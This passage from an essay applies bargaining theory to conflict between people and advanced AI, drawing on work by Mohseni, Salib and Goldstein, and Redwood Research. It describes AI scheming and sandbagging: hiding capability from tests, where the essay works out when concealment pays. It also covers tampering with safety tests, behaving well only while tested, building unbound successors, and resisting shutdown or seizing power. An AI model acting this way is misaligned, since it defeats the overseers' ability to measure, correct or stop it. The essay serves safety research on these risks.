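Threatening to punish the AI for attacking does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Giving the AI a right not to be deleted is unreliable too. The AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Both are possible if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999. People would also lose something by honouring the right, so the AI might expect them to repeal it.

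The two sides could not rely on a contract not to fight, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue the attacker. Salib and Goldstein instead want AIs to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. An AI could then sell people a cancer treatment in exchange for computing power, and a court could enforce the deal. Over many such deals, the value of future trade could exceed anything either side might gain by attacking. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

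Suppose that in the two-period example, trade is worth an extra 0.1 to each side in each period and war would end it. People could then get up to 1.1 in the first period. In the second, there would be 1.2 to divide and the AI would still insist on 0.7, leaving people 0.5. Their total of 1.6 is more than the 1.5 they expect from war, so peace becomes possible. But if the AI had no use for trade by the second period, their total would be only 1.4, and they would again do better to fight at the start.

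Mohseni argues more generally that legal rights support trade only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the rules, and that this advantage disappears as the AI stops needing people. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to last longer than many assume, because even an AI that was better at everything might leave some work to people if its own time was worth more on other tasks. That would protect people only if their work were worth more to the AI than the resources they used. Salib and Goldstein also limit their proposal to AI of moderate power and accept that law may do little about systems that could reliably overpower humanity.

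Trade does not guarantee peace, even between partners who need each other. Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

### Promises made before power shifts

People might do better to secure an AI's promises while they can still stop it from becoming stronger. In Mohseni's two-period model, people can halt development after the first period and keep the terms they already have. They halt it if they expect worse terms later, even when continuing could have made both sides better off. If the AI can bind itself to terms for the second period, people don't have to give up those gains. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to enforce an AI's commitments before the AI has more bargaining power.

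Enforcing the agreement is difficult because the AI may eventually outthink whoever designed the enforcement. If another AI enforces the agreement, people have to trust that one instead.

States have a similar problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. A penalty for breaking that promise may look large today but be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, and a government's intentions can change when its leaders do. An AI's promises would have both weaknesses, since a penalty could also become trivial to the AI, and a later version might have different goals from the version that made the deal.

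One approach Patell and Guest discuss is to make an attack difficult or impossible. An AI might do this by leaving the factories that make its chips under human control, but people would have to be sure that it was not building others.

### Slowing the shift

Limits on AI progress would reduce the need for promises. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. In the two-period example, peace becomes possible if the AI's later chance of winning stays below 0.6 instead of reaching 0.8.

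Any company or country that broke such a cap would gain an advantage over those that kept it. To enforce a cap, people must also know how capable an AI is, and the cap may give the AI a reason to hide this. In another of Mohseni's models, people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, but such systems are rare enough that people let an AI continue if it appears weak. Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to the AI and that tests detect concealment 30% of the time. Hiding its strength is then worth 7 on average, so the AI hides it if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 7.

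A well-intentioned AI would also hide its strength if it wanted to be allowed to continue, so concealment would not be evidence of bad intentions. A strong AI's incentive to appear weak is the opposite of the usual one in bargaining, where a weak state gains by exaggerating its strength.

Mohseni concludes that the decision to halt should not depend on capability alone. Better tests would also help, since hiding capability would be worth only 0.5 if they detected concealment 95% of the time. A milder response to capability, such as closer monitoring, would give the AI less reason to hide it.

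### Deals with today's systems and their successors

Some researchers want to bargain with AI systems before those systems become dangerous. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over but could help people stop stronger ones built later. For example, an AI might admit that it had tampered with a safety test in return for money or computing power. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes deals for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. People would pay the AI after the term ended if they could verify that it had behaved and would spend the payment acceptably.

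The AI has good reason to doubt that people would pay. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people have a lot of control over what an AI sees and believes, and researchers often test models in invented situations without telling them. The more the AI doubts it will be paid, the more people have to offer. If it would confess for a guaranteed payment of 10 but thinks there is only a one in four chance that people will pay, they have to offer 40.

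Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes one proposed remedy, in which companies mark genuine offers with a tag they never use in tests and compensate AIs they have deceived for safety research. Companies might then have to give up some useful tests. An AI with internet access could check an offer more easily, but developers have good reason to keep an AI they suspect of scheming offline. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that people can complete and verify soon, so the AI doesn't have to rely on long-term promises.

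Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic have tried a small version of such a settlement. They let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. According to Transformer, Claude accepted more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objections directly to Fish. The experiment suggests that a model can respond to an offer, but it is weak evidence that payment would satisfy an AI planning a takeover.

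Payments could also backfire. An AI that knew it could be paid for evidence of its own scheming might scheme and save the evidence to sell. If it confessed, its developers would probably retrain it or refuse to release it, so it might lose more than the payment was worth. It is also unclear whether a deal with one copy would bind the others.

### Where an AI might bargain better than a state

An AI might be able to prove its intentions in ways that governments can't. People who had its weights could test copies in thousands of situations and look for cases where it broke its word. The AI could also let them change it so that keeping the agreement became one of its goals. The agreement might then survive a shift in power, because the AI's commitment would not depend on what it could gain by fighting later.

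An AI that runs as identical copies might also avoid some political obstacles to peace. None of the copies would need to fear exile or prison after a bad settlement, as Goemans thinks Germany's leaders did in 1917.

People can't yet read a model's goals reliably from its weights, and an AI that recognised the tests could behave well during them and differently afterwards. People would also have to know that the copy they inspected was the same as those running elsewhere, and that it had not built a successor that wasn't bound by the agreement. Mohseni points out that a binding constraint inside an AI is a form of alignment. A settlement that relied on such a constraint would therefore require people to solve at least part of the alignment problem that made the settlement necessary.

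The AI could not inspect people in the same way, and a later government could undo an earlier one's promises. People could make some promises more credible by giving what they had promised to an independent trustee, or by handing it over in stages as the AI did its part. This would work for money or computing power, but not for a promise never to shut the AI down, which people could break after the AI had given them everything they wanted.
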